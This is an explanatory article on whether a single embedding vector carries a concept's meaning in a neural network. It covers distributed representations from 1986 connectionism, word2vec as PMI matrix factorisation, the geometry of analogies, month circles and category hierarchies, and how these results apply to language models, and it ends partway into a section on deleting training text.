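# Whether a single embedding vector carries the meaning of a concept in a neural network

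## What are embedding vectors and distributed representations?

An embedding vector is the list of numbers that a neural network uses to represent a word, an image or some other item. In a distributed representation, each concept is a pattern across many of the network's elements, and each element takes part in representing many concepts. Both ideas go back at least to the connectionist research of the 1980s, which modelled thought with networks of simple elements instead of explicit symbols and rules. They are now routine in engineering, and a language model first turns every piece of text into vectors. It is harder to say whether one such vector carries the meaning of a concept, partly because "the vector" can refer to several things inside a network and "carries" can have several meanings.

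### Units, weights and vectors

A neural network consists of units, simple computing elements loosely modelled on nerve cells. On a given input, each unit has an activation, which is a single number. Each connection between units has a weight. If the weight is positive, activity in one unit raises activity in the next, and if it is negative, activity in one lowers activity in the other. As Rogers and McClelland (2014) describe in *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25*, a retrospective on the connectionist programme, every unit multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function to get its own activation.

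Some units receive input from outside, some deliver the output, and hidden units sit between them. In a network that learns, training determines what the hidden units stand for, without anyone deciding it beforehand. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the difference between the network's outputs and the desired ones. The best-known method, back-propagation, calculates how changing each weight would change the error, then adjusts the weight to reduce it.

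The activations of a group of units, listed in a fixed order, form a vector. For example, four units might have the activations (1, 1, 1, 0). Geometrically, a vector is a point in a space with one dimension per unit, or an arrow from the origin to that point.

The usual way to compare two vectors is the dot product, which is calculated by multiplying them position by position and adding up the products. For (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), the dot product is 2. Singh (2024) points out in *Natural Language Processing* that this measure favours long vectors. If every number in one vector doubles, so does the dot product, although the vector still points the same way. The cosine corrects for this by dividing the dot product by the product of the vectors' lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. In the example, that gives 2 / (√3 × √2), or about 0.82.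 A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and a cosine of 0 means that they are perpendicular.

The weighted sum inside a unit is the dot product of the incoming activations and the unit's weights. A unit therefore responds to how far the incoming vector extends in the direction of its weight vector. Much of the later interest in directions comes from this fact.

### Where a concept may sit in a language model

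Language models predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the transformer the standard architecture for large language models. Three different vectors in a transformer could be called "the vector for *ring*".

One kind of embedding vector is the token embedding, the fixed vector that the model looks up before it takes any context into account. The vectors form a table with one row per token. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model, the tutorial *Embeddings* gives a table of roughly 248,320 rows by 1,024 columns, or about 254 million numbers. A token such as *ring* has the same row whether the text is about a wedding, a boxing match or a telephone. The teaching page *Text, Tokens, and Numbers* describes a static vector for *ring* as an average over all the word's uses.

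Another candidate is the hidden state, the vector that the model computes for a token in a given sentence at a given layer. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2025) describe it as a stream for each token that runs upward through the layers, with each layer adding its result. Attention layers can move information from one token's stream into another's, while feedforward layers process each token separately. By the middle layers, the vector for *ring* in "the boxer climbed into the ring" may well contain information from *boxer*. Each occurrence of a word therefore has its own hidden state at each layer.

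The last candidate is a direction that many hidden states share. If the vectors from passages about boxing all extend far along one direction and other vectors do not, that direction is a reasonable candidate for the concept of boxing, though it is not the vector of any word. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note on how networks encode features, cites the classic example, Mikolov's 2013 finding that word embeddings represent properties such as gender and plurality as different directions.

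Evidence about one of these places does not necessarily apply to the others. The token embedding of *ring* is the same in every sentence, so it cannot indicate which kind of ring a sentence is about, but the hidden state a few layers up often can.

### Local and distributed codes

The simplest way to represent concepts in a network is to give each its own unit. This is a local representation, and neuroscientists nickname its extreme version the "grandmother cell". In vector form, each concept is a list of zeros with a single one, called a "one-hot" vector. These vectors don't capture which concepts are similar. Krishna (2026) illustrates this drawback in a university lecture with a web search. Someone looking for a Seattle motel would also want pages about Seattle hotels, but the one-hot vectors for *motel* and *hotel* have their ones in different positions. Their dot product is therefore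 zero, the same as for *motel* and *conference*.

The table below codes four concepts over four units, once locally and once with invented distributed patterns.

| Concept | Local code (units 1 to 4) | Distributed code (units 1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| chimpanzee | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 0 |
| gorilla | 0 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| gibbon | 0 0 1 0 | 1 1 0 1 |
| onion | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 1 |

In the local code, every pair of concepts has a cosine of 0. In the distributed code, the cosine is 0.82 for chimpanzee and gorilla, 0.41 for chimpanzee and onion, and 0 for gorilla and onion, so similarity between vectors reflects similarity between concepts. The drawback is that no single unit identifies a concept. Unit 3 is active for both chimpanzee and onion, so telling them apart requires the whole pattern. The distributed code also cannot show two concepts at once, because chimpanzee and onion together switch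 on all four units, and so do gibbon and onion. The local code can represent arbitrary sets of items, which Olah counts among its advantages.

The term "distributed" is also broad. It covers codes that use superposition, meaning they store more features than a vector has dimensions, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) notes that a code can be fully distributed without any superposition.

### The case for distributed codes in 1986

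Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart made the classic argument for distributed representations in *Distributed Representations*, published in 1986 in *Parallel Distributed Processing*. They conceded that local codes are easier to understand and build, but argued that distributed codes make better use of the hardware and have useful properties that local codes lack.

Automatic generalisation is the most important of these. Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it a little more likely that gorillas do too. A network can do the same with the patterns in the table. Suppose an extra unit signals "likes onions" by adding up the activations of units 1 to 4, each multiplied by a weight that starts at zero. Training on the fact about chimpanzees raises the weights from the three active units to one third each, so the chimpanzee pattern yields 1. The gorilla pattern shares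 two of those units, so it yields 0.67 without any training on gorillas. In the local code, the gorilla pattern would still yield 0, and the network would need another mechanism to generalise.

Hinton and colleagues then add that gibbons and orangutans do not like onions. The estimate for gorillas should fall, because the liking now seems particular to chimpanzees, though it may stay above its initial value. The toy code shows this effect with gibbons alone. After repeated small corrections make the output right for both chimpanzees and gibbons, the four weights are 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and −0.4, and the output for gorillas falls to 0.4. Most of the knowledge has moved to unit 3, which distinguishes chimpanzees from the other apes.

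This works because the chapter specifies patterns in which one group of units is identical for all apes, and so represents the type, while another group tells the apes apart. A badly chosen code generalises badly. Even with these patterns, the onion gets a score of 0.2 for liking onions because its pattern shares unit 3 with the chimpanzee's. When such generalisation is unwelcome, Hinton and colleagues call it interference.

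### Where a concept is when nobody is thinking of it

A conventional computer stores each item at an address. In the network of the 1986 chapter, different items are different patterns over the same units, and only one of those patterns can be present at a time. Inactive patterns, the chapter argues, "do not exist anywhere". The connection strengths persist, and the network can use them to re-create a pattern when part of it appears. Each connection helps store many patterns, so it is impossible to point to where a particular memory is stored.

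The network can then retrieve a memory from a partial description of its content. The chapter's example is a request for an actor who is intelligent and a politician. The description activates some units, which influence others, and the activity settles into the stable pattern that fits best, even if part of the description is wrong. Recall and plausible invention are therefore hard to tell apart, because in both the network settles into a stable pattern. That pattern is a genuine memory if it occurred before and training stored it, and a confabulation if it happens to be stable because of how the weights accommodate several other patterns.

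A distributed scheme can add a new concept without an unused unit, by changing many weights very slightly to make a new pattern stable. A local scheme has to find an unused unit with the right connections. Hinton and colleagues calculate that among a million units, each connected at random to ten thousand others, the chance that at least one connects to all six units in a particular set is one in a million.

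This complicates the idea that a vector carries a concept. An activation vector exists only while the network is running, and any lasting information about the concept is in the weights. A modern token embedding is a partial exception because it is stored permanently in a table. But that table is itself a set of weights, and the hidden states the model computes from it are temporary.

### Coarse coding

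The 1986 chapter also considers how units can register the position of a dot in a plane. The local solution is to divide the plane into small, non-overlapping zones, with one unit per zone. Accuracy then grows only with the square root of the number of units, and in a space of *k* dimensions, only with the *k*th root. In six dimensions, for example, a million units can distinguish only ten positions along each dimension.

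Coarse coding uses large, overlapping zones instead. Each unit is active whenever the dot lies anywhere inside its zone, so a dot activates many units. To measure the accuracy, Hinton and colleagues slide the dot along a straight line and count how often the set of active units changes. It changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a zone, which happens twice for each zone that the line passes through. The line passes through every zone whose centre lies within one radius of it. In a plane these centres fill a strip whose width is proportional to the radius *r*. In *k* dimensions they fill a cylinder whose cross-section is proportional to *r* to the power *k* − 1. With *n* units, the accuracy *a* is therefore

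*a* ∝ *n* × *r*^(*k* − 1)

In six dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 2^5, or 32. The combination of active units becomes far more specific even though each unit is less specific on its own.

The chapter describes two limits of coarse coding. First, the features present at any one time must be sparse. If many dots crowd together, each zone contains several of them and the pattern no longer distinguishes one arrangement from another. As a rule of thumb, the zones should be about as wide as the spacing between dots. Second, coarse coding helps only where the effect a feature should have is roughly the average of its neighbours' effects, because neighbouring positions share most of their active units and so affect the rest of the network in similar ways.

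For positions in space that condition nearly always holds at a fine enough scale. For words it plainly does not, since *cat* and *cot* look alike and mean quite different things. Hinton and colleagues took this as their hard case. They replaced zones with sets of words: a unit responds to every word in some set, and a word is the one item that belongs to all the active sets. Each active unit supports all the features of meaning that occur anywhere in its set, and a feature switches on only if every active unit supports it. A wrong feature can slip through by chance, with probability

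*f* = (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*w* − 1))^*u*

where *p* is the share of words that have the feature, *w* the number of words in each set and *u* the number of active units. With *p* at 1%, sets of 20 words and 10 active units, *f* is about 1 in 40 million. With *p* at 20% it is about 0.87, and the scheme fails. Rare features make vague units workable.

A network can learn to handle harder cases. The chapter reports a small network with 20 intermediate units that learned to link 20 three-letter strings to random meanings, in which each feature had a 20% chance of being present. It reached 99.9% accuracy. Removing one intermediate unit slightly raised the error rate for several words instead of losing any one word entirely, which suggests that no single unit stored a single word. The damaged network made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, and 83 of those errors were exactly the meaning of another word.

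### The binding problem

If one group of units codes a dot's horizontal position in a plane and another codes its vertical position, two dots activate two units in each group, and the pattern does not show which horizontal value goes with which vertical one. This is the binding problem, and larger zones do not solve it. A unit for each combination of values would solve it but would require a great many units. Units for some well-chosen combinations are often enough.

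For sentences, the chapter proposes a separate group of units for each role. In "chimpanzees like onions", the chimpanzee pattern occupies the group for the one who likes and the onion pattern occupies the group for the thing liked, so the two patterns no longer interfere with each other. But the same concept may then have quite different vectors in different roles, and the network needs a way to translate between them. Binding is still an issue for current models. *Relational Composition* (2024) warns that some of their vectors may point to an item rather than describe it.

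### A network that found its own patterns

So far, a person has chosen the patterns, and how well the network generalised has depended on that choice. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) showed that a network could learn the patterns through training. Hinton used two family trees with identical structure, one English and one Italian, each with 12 people. A set of 104 facts of the form "Colin has-aunt Jennifer" describes both trees completely.

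The input was local, with one unit for each of the 24 people and one for each of 12 relationships, so all people were equally similar at the start. The 24 person units fed a layer of 6 units, the relationship units fed another 6, and further layers led to 24 output units that gave the answer. Since only one person unit is active at a time, the six weights leading out of it determine that person's pattern. These weights play the same role as a row of the embedding table in a language model.

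Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts, going through them 1,500 times, and then examined the weights. One of the six units mainly separated English from Italian people. Another encoded generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle one, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The inputs didn't label generations or branches, but the network learned these features because they make the facts easier to predict. Nationality had little effect on the other units, so each English person had nearly the same pattern as their Italian counterpart, and the network could apply what it learned about one family tree to the other.

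None of the six units coded a person's sex. According to Hinton, this feature would have been redundant because the relationship already determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman). The vector for a person reflected what was useful for the task, which is not necessarily what a human would record about someone.

One run of the network correctly completed all four facts left out of training, and a second run, from different random starting weights, completed three. Eight test answers are few, but they are better evidence than the count suggests because simple association would have favored wrong answers. In training, the person in each test question had appeared with other answers and never with the correct one.

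### Three senses of "carries"

Hinton's network is small enough that we can see what it might mean to say that the six numbers for Colin carry the concept of Colin, or the concept of being English.

They might mean that the concept is *readable*, meaning that some procedure can decode it from the vector. The standard tool is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the vector's numbers that researchers train to predict whether a concept is present. Nationality is readable from Colin's vector, since one unit is nearly enough to identify it. Readability is a weak property, though, because a probe may assemble a concept that the network does not use. Olah imagines a local code with one unit for each combination of colour and shape. A probe can detect "red" there by adding up the units for red circles, red squares and so on, but he thinks it wrong to say that the code has a feature for red.

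A stronger claim is that the vector is *effective*, meaning that inserting it into the network evokes the concept. Testing this requires an intervention, whereas testing readability requires only a measurement. In Hinton's network, those six activations are all the later layers receive about the person. If an experimenter replaced Colin's activations with those of Alfonso, his Italian counterpart, and asked for an aunt, the output would be the same as for Alfonso. The corresponding experiment in language models is steering, in which researchers add a vector to the hidden states and observe how the text changes.

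The most ambitious claim is that the vector is *self-contained*, so that it would have its meaning without the network. Colin's six numbers seem to support this claim much less well. If we shuffle the order of the six units and move their connections with them, every person's vector changes but the network behaves exactly as before. Hinton was wary of saying what a unit's activity means. He preferred to list the people for whom the unit is active, and that list is available only to someone who has the network or a record of what it does. However, shuffling doesn't change the dot products between people's vectors, so a whole collection of vectors might keep some meaning that a single vector lacks outside its network.

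## How does training text become the numbers in a vector?

Hinton's family-tree network learned its vectors from facts he had written out for it, whereas word vectors are learned from ordinary, unlabelled text. The method relies on the distributional hypothesis that words that appear in similar contexts have similar meanings. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, trace this hypothesis to the linguist Zellig Harris. *Tea* and *coffee* both appear near *cup* and *drink*, so a procedure that gives similar vectors to words with similar neighbours will put them close together. A weakness of the hypothesis is that words with opposite meanings, such as *hot* and *cold*, also have similar neighbours.

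Word2vec is the best-understood procedure for turning text into vectors. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, reported that it took less than a day to learn good vectors from 1.6 billion words. Each word gets one vector that stays the same in every sentence, much like a token embedding in a language model. The method is simple enough that researchers can now closely approximate the vectors a given text will produce, which nobody can yet do for a large language model.

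### One training step

The skip-gram version of word2vec learns by predicting a word's neighbours. The program takes each word in the text in turn as the centre and adjusts the vectors to make the words within a few positions on either side more probable. Training adjusts two vectors for every word, an input vector that represents the word when it is at the centre and an output vector that represents it as a candidate neighbour. People usually keep only the input vectors.

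Rong (2014), in *word2vec Parameter Learning Explained*, derives what happens in one step. Each candidate neighbour gets a score, the dot product of its output vector and the centre word's input vector. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The error *e* of a candidate is its predicted probability minus the correct value, which is 1 for the word that actually appeared and 0 for all others. With a small number η, the learning rate, the updates are:

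new output vector of candidate *j* = old output vector − η × *e*ⱼ × input vector of the centre word

new input vector of the centre word = old input vector − η × (sum over all *j* of *e*ⱼ × output vector of *j*)

The word that appeared has a negative error, so its output vector moves towards the centre word's input vector, meaning that their dot product grows. The other output vectors move away from that input vector, and the more the model overestimated a word, the further its vector moves. The centre word's input vector moves towards the output vector of the word that appeared and away from the others. No other input vector changes.

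In an invented example with two-number vectors, *tea* appears next to *cup*, the only candidates are *cup*, *milk* and *tyre*, and η is 0.3.

| Vector | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| *tea* (input) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.2) |
| *cup* (output) | (0, 1) | (0.2, 1) |
| *milk* (output) | (0, 1) | (−0.1, 1) |
| *tyre* (output) | (0, −1) | (−0.1, −1) |

All three scores start at 0, so each candidate has a probability of one third, and the errors are −2/3, 1/3 and 1/3. After the step, the scores are 0.4 for *cup*, 0.1 for *milk* and −0.3 for *tyre*. The score for *milk* rose even though *milk* did not appear and the step moved its output vector away from *tea*. This happened because *tea* moved towards *cup*, whose output vector was already similar to that of *milk*. In real training, that similarity would have come from other sentences, perhaps ones that don't contain *tea*.

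No word's vector can be worked out on its own, because the vector for *tea*, for example, depends on the output vectors of its neighbours, which depend on the input vectors of all the words they have appeared beside, and so on through the vocabulary. Rong compares the vectors to objects joined by strings, pulling one another back and forth until their relative positions settle.

Changing every output vector at every step is too slow for a large vocabulary, so the popular variant of word2vec uses negative sampling. For each real pair of neighbouring words, the program draws *k* random words as false neighbours. Training then raises the dot product of the real pair's vectors and lowers the dot products for the false pairs.

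### The table behind the vectors

Levy and Goldberg worked out where these pushes balance. Take a word and a possible neighbour, and let *x* be the dot product of their vectors. Over the whole text, the pair turns up *R* times as a real pair and about *F* times as a false one. Each real appearance pushes *x* up by σ(−*x*), and each false one pushes it down by σ(*x*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). The pushes cancel when *R* × σ(−*x*) = *F* × σ(*x*). Since σ(*x*)/σ(−*x*) is simply e^*x*, this means that e^*x* = *R*/*F*. The number of false appearances is *k* times the number of real ones that chance alone would produce, so

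*x* = log(*P*(word, neighbour) / (*P*(word) × *P*(neighbour))) − log *k*

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two words appear near each other than they would by chance. With *k* at 5, the value for a pair that appears together ten times as often as chance settles at log 2, or 0.69, and the value for a pair at chance level settles at −1.61.

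The PMI values of all the pairs form a table with a row for every word and a column for every neighbour. Training pushes the vectors towards values whose dot products match the table's entries minus the constant log *k*. Mathematically, this is matrix factorisation, which splits one large table into two smaller ones, although the program never builds the large table and handles only a few pairs at a time.

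The result is exact only if the vectors are long enough for each dot product to vary independently of the others, and in practice they are far too short. Levy and Goldberg used the English Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words, so the table has about 36 billion cells. Even at 1,000 numbers per vector, the two sets of vectors contain only 379 million numbers, or one for every 95 cells. The vectors must therefore compress the table, and it matters a great deal which errors the compression makes.

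Word2vec does not find the compressed table with the smallest total squared error. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of vectors on analogy questions such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" Accuracy was 68.0% with word2vec's vectors but only 8.4% with vectors from a least-squares fit to the PMI table. The least-squares fit does poorly because pairs that almost never co-occur have hugely negative PMI (the logarithm of zero is minus infinity), so they dominate the squared error. Setting all the negative values to zero raised accuracy to 50.6%, still well below word2vec's.

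Karkada and colleagues got much closer by simplifying the training objective instead of its solution. They replaced word2vec's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, with an approximation that is accurate while the vectors are small. *The Spectral Underpinning of word2vec* (2020) had already used a similar expansion. If *r* is the ratio of actual to chance co-occurrence, the simplified training aims at a table with the entries

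2 × (*r* − 1) / (*r* + 1)

This is almost the same as log *r* when *r* is near 1, but it never falls below −2, so rare pairs can no longer dominate. Vectors trained this way reached 65.1% accuracy on the analogy questions, and their main components were very similar to word2vec's.

The final vectors of the simplified version have an exact formula, which uses the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector assigns one number to every word in a special way. Go along any word's row, multiply each cell by the number of the word in that column, and add up the products. The total is always the row word's own number times a fixed factor, the eigenvalue. Patterns that account for a lot of the table have large eigenvalues. In the form that Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, give it, the formula is

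component of a word's vector = the word's entry in an eigenvector × √|eigenvalue|

with one component per eigenvector. A vector of 200 numbers uses the 200 strongest eigenvectors and drops the rest.

In the 2025 experiments, which used 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the leading eigenvectors corresponded to topics common on Wikipedia, such as biography, government and geography. The words nearest to the first eigenvector were personal names such as *jones* and *scott*, those nearest to the second included *government* and *council*, and those nearest to the third included *adjacent* and *located*. By the hundredth eigenvector, the nearest words had no recognisable theme.

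Training also adds the components one at a time. A component with eigenvalue λ emerges after about (1/λ) × log(λ/*s*²) units of time, where *s* is its initial size. If *s*² is 0.0001, a component with an eigenvalue of 4 takes about 2.6 units of time to emerge, and one with an eigenvalue of 1 takes 9.2. If training stops early, the vectors therefore contain little besides the broad topics.

The derivation assumes a weighting that treats all word pairs alike, very small starting vectors and training in infinitely small steps, and it gives each word one vector instead of two. Despite these simplifications, the predicted course of learning matched actual runs well, including runs with word2vec's usual starting values.

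Training depends only on the dot products between vectors, which stay the same if all the vectors rotate together about the origin. Two runs on the same text can therefore give *tea* entirely different numbers and be equally good. As with the shuffled units in Hinton's network, training fixes only how the whole collection is arranged.

### King, queen, man and woman

A famous property of word vectors is that king − man + woman lands near queen. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain it with a model small enough to work through by hand. They treat each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, each of which independently affects how often two words co-occur. Each attribute has a strength, *s*. In the simplest case, where both values of an attribute are equally common, the attribute multiplies the co-occurrence ratio by 1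 + *s* if the words share its value and by 1 − *s* if they differ.

Let there be two attributes, royal and male, each with a strength of 0.5. Sharing a value multiplies the ratio by 1.5, and differing multiplies it by 0.5. For a word paired with itself the ratio is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. For *king* and *queen*, which differ only in sex, it is 0.75, and for *king* and *woman*, which differ in both attributes, it is 0.25. These strengths are chosen for illustration and don't come from any text. The natural logarithms of the ratios make up the PMI table:

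| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 0.811 | −0.288 | −0.288 | −1.386 |
| queen | −0.288 | 0.811 | −1.386 | −0.288 |
| man | −0.288 | −1.386 | 0.811 | −0.288 |
| woman | −1.386 | −0.288 | −0.288 | 0.811 |

The royal pattern assigns ½ to *king* and *queen* and −½ to *man* and *woman*. The weighted sum along the row for *king* is ½ × (0.811 − 0.288 + 0.288 + 1.386) = 1.099, which is 2.197 times the pattern's entry for *king*. The other three rows give the same factor, so the royal pattern is an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 2.197. The male pattern, with ½ for *king* and *man* and −½ for *queen* and *woman*, is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue by the same arithmetic.

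The matrix for four words has four eigenvectors. One of the remaining two gives every word the same number, so it doesn't distinguish them. The other gives *king* and *woman* one sign and *queen* and *man* the opposite sign. Its eigenvalue is exactly 0, so the logarithms contain no information about combinations of attributes beyond what each attribute contributes separately.

Each coordinate is ½ × √2.197, or 0.741, with a plus or a minus sign:

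| Word | Royal | Male |
|---|---|---|
| king | 0.741 | 0.741 |
| queen | 0.741 | −0.741 |
| man | −0.741 | 0.741 |
| woman | −0.741 | −0.741 |

For king − man + woman, the royal coordinate is 0.741 + 0.741 − 0.741 = 0.741, and the male coordinate is 0.741 − 0.741 − 0.741 = −0.741. The third coordinate, which comes from the eigenvector with equal entries, is the same for all four words, so the sum leaves it unchanged. The result is exactly the vector for *queen*.

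Vector arithmetic depends on the logarithm because independent attributes multiply the ratios, and the logarithm turns that multiplication into addition. Without it, the table of raw ratios has eigenvalues of 4, 2, 2 and 1, so the combination pattern no longer disappears. The pattern adds a coordinate of 0.5 for *king* and *woman* and −0.5 for *queen* and *man*. In that coordinate, king − man + woman equals 1.5, which is so far from *queen* that both *king* and *woman* are now closer to the result.

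Korchinski and colleagues prove that with PMI the analogies are exact for attributes of any number or strength. With raw ratios, near-perfect analogies require weak attributes of similar strength and vectors that leave out the combination patterns. Their measurements on Wikipedia are consistent with this. Vectors based on logarithms always did better, and their accuracy rose with the number of dimensions before levelling off.

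### How well the analogies work in practice

Real words fit this pattern less neatly, if only because many have several meanings; a queen can also be a chess piece or a bee. To test how much of the pattern remains, Karkada and colleagues examined families of about 30 word pairs, such as *went* and *going*, and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. The differences within a family would be identical if the pattern held perfectly, but they consisted of a common part plus what looked like random noise. The common part was concentrated in a few strong eigenvectors, and for the verb pairs many of these had to do with history or change over time. As training added components, the common part at first stood out more clearly, but later the noise began to obscure it. Families whose common part stood out more at its peak also had higher analogy scores.

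The training text determines the gender difference only on average, so the difference between the vectors for *king* and *queen* is a noisy sample of it. A score of 68.0% means the method fails on nearly a third of the questions, even though it chooses from only 10,000 words. The analogy test, which goes back to Mikolov, has 19,544 questions in 13 families. Several families are about grammar (*hand* is to *hands* as *rat* is to *rats*), so the score partly measures how well the vectors track word endings.

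The scoring is also lenient, because an answer counts as correct if the right word has the nearest vector, however far away it is. Karkada and colleagues found that as the number of dimensions grows, japan + (paris − france) can land further from *tokyo* and still count as correct, because the competing words are further away too. Scores can therefore be high even when the parallelograms are quite rough.

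### Months on a circle, years on a curve

In 2026 Karkada and colleagues extended the same mathematics from yes-or-no attributes such as royalty to words that lie along a continuous scale, such as the months. They start from a symmetry in ordinary text: how often two months co-occur, relative to chance, depends almost entirely on how far apart they are. *April* and *May* are associated about as strongly as *September* and *October*. On Wikipedia the association falls off roughly exponentially with distance.

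In a 12-by-12 table with this symmetry, each row is the row above shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such table are waves that run around the year. In a slow wave, with one peak and one trough per year, each month has nearly the same value as its neighbours. Its strongest associations are with those neighbours, so the products of association and wave value along its row reinforce one another, and the eigenvalue is large. In a fast wave that alternates between plus and minus, these products largely cancel, and the eigenvalue is small.

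Every wave except the constant one and the fastest has a cosine and a sine version with equal eigenvalues. If January is month 0, the two strongest coordinates of month *m* are proportional to cos(30° × *m*) and sin(30° × *m*). January is then at (1, 0), April at (0, 1), July at (−1, 0) and October at (0, −1), and the twelve months form a circle in calendar order, although nothing in the training objective refers to a calendar. Such circles have since become evidence in the dispute over whether each concept has its own direction.

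The faster waves bend the circle into further dimensions. For an exponential fall-off with range *σ*, the *n*th wave has an amplitude proportional to

1 / √(1 + *σ*²π²*n*²)

on a scale where the whole year has length 2. If the association shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) for every two months of distance, then the second wave has about 62% of the amplitude of the first, and the third about 44%. Strictly speaking the formula is for a great many evenly spaced words, so for twelve months these figures are approximate. They do show that the circle is only the most prominent part of a more crumpled loop.

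Historical years follow a similar rule, except that a timeline has two ends, so the waves no longer complete a whole number of cycles. The strongest component runs roughly from the early years to the late ones, and the next separates the middle of the period from both ends. Plotting one against the other gives an open curve. Places on a map have two dimensions and are unevenly spaced, so there is no neat formula for them. Karkada and colleagues instead calculated the eigenvectors numerically for 48 US states, assuming that co-occurrence depends only on distance. The strongest eigenvectors again varied slowly across the map.

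The waves also explain why linear probes can read dates and coordinates from vectors in language models, as several groups have found. A weighted sum of slow and fast waves can approximate a straight line, and each additional wave improves the fit. If the probe has *r* components available, the bound on its squared error falls in proportion to 1/*r* for a timeline, but more slowly, as 1/√*r*, for a map. A probe can therefore read an event's date just because nearby years tend to appear together in text, so its success is not enough to show that the network has learned anything further about time.

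### How categories split

Co-occurrence can also produce a hierarchy of categories. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) use WordNet, a database that links each noun to more general ones, so that *bird* leads up to *animal* and *animal* to *organism*. They define the distance between two words as the number of links between them and find that average co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially as this distance increases.

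Their example is a tree with *organism* at the top, *plant* and *animal* below it, and *flower*, *tree*, *bird* and *fish* at the bottom. The fitted association is 1.97 for a word with itself and shrinks by a factor of about 3.4 with each link. It is 0.17 for *flower* and *tree*, which are two links apart, and 0.014 for *flower* and *bird*, which are four apart. In the matrix of these associations, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, about 3.5, has the same sign for all seven words. The next, at about 2.7, gives plants and animals opposite signs. Two more, at 1.8, separate *flower* from *tree* and *bird* from *fish*. The split between plants and animals has a larger eigenvalue than these finer splits because all six words below *organism* contribute to it, and the association between each category and its own members increases it further.

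Nava and Wyart prove that this coarse-to-fine order holds in any regular binary tree if the association is positive and falls with distance. Together with the earlier result on the order of learning, their result implies that word vectors should separate plants from animals before they separate birds from fish.

To test the predictions, the researchers sampled thousands of small trees from WordNet and measured how much the space spanned by the strongest eigenvectors of the word vectors overlapped with the predicted space. The overlap was well above that for the same trees with shuffled labels. However, they excluded words with more than one meaning and used only trees in which every general term has two suitable subcategories, so it's unclear how well the pattern would hold for an ordinary, ambiguous vocabulary.

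### How far this carries over to large language models

A large language model predicts the next token from all the text before it, not from pairs of neighbouring words. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, argue that this training also factorises a table, but one whose columns are whole contexts instead of single words and whose entries depend on whether a given word ever follows a given context. They trained models on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". The strongest component separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals. Models again learn the stronger components first.

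The argument treats the vector for each context as freely adjustable, although a real transformer has to compute it from the tokens. It also relies on results for vectors with at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. Models such as Qwen3.5-0.8B have far fewer dimensions, so the theory is at best a guide to what happens in them.

The direct comparisons are more persuasive. Karkada and colleagues find the predicted circle of months and the open curve of years in the internal vectors of large language models, along with similar map components for the US states. Nava and Wyart find the coarse-to-fine splits in the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. The model uses these vectors to score each possible next token.

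Two sets of vectors can have the same geometry for different reasons, which matters when interpreting the results on hierarchy. Park and colleagues had earlier found that, in language models, the step from the vector for *animal* to the vector for *bird* is nearly perpendicular to the *animal* vector itself. They argued that this geometry serves a function, since changing bird to fish should not change the probability that the thing is an animal. Nava and Wyart found nearly the same right angles in vectors built only from their fitted co-occurrence curve. They conclude that the geometry may be useful to a model but does not arise because it is useful. Their result shows that no special mechanism for hierarchy is needed, but it seems too strong to rule out that usefulness also plays a part in a large model, where training rewards whatever improves prediction.

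The word *May* is also a verb, and its static vector has to cover both uses. Karkada and colleagues observe that when a prompt makes it clear that the month is meant, the arrangement of the months' vectors becomes more circular from layer to layer. The model is computing part of the circle as it runs, and their theory does not cover that computation.

In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) measured how the vectors change between layers in models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B. For every pair of tokens, they averaged the attention from one to the other over a large body of text. Using these averages in place of the model's actual attention, they could predict how each token's average vector changes from layer to layer, and did so better than with a predictor based on co-occurrence. The averages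 correlate strongly with co-occurrence, which may be why the simpler co-occurrence theory works as well as it does.

They also replaced attention with its average in three sizes of Pythia, a family of models with copies saved throughout training. Early in training, this did not affect how well the models predicted real text. It began to worsen their predictions around when the models learned to continue patterns from earlier in the prompt, and the effect grew as training went on.

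## Which parts of the training data does a vector depend on?

Word vectors affect one another throughout training, so in a sense each depends on the whole text, but most of these dependencies could be too small to matter. The direct way to test this is to remove some of the text, retrain and see what changes. The results vary a great deal depending on which property of the vectors one measures.

### Deleting the evidence

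The vector king − man + woman can evidently land near queen even if no sentence in the training text contains both *king* and *queen*. In 2020, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos tested whether such analogies depend on the text often mentioning kings together with queens and men together with women. They deleted every sentence that contained both words of such a pair. Karkada and colleagues report that the analogies stayed accurate.

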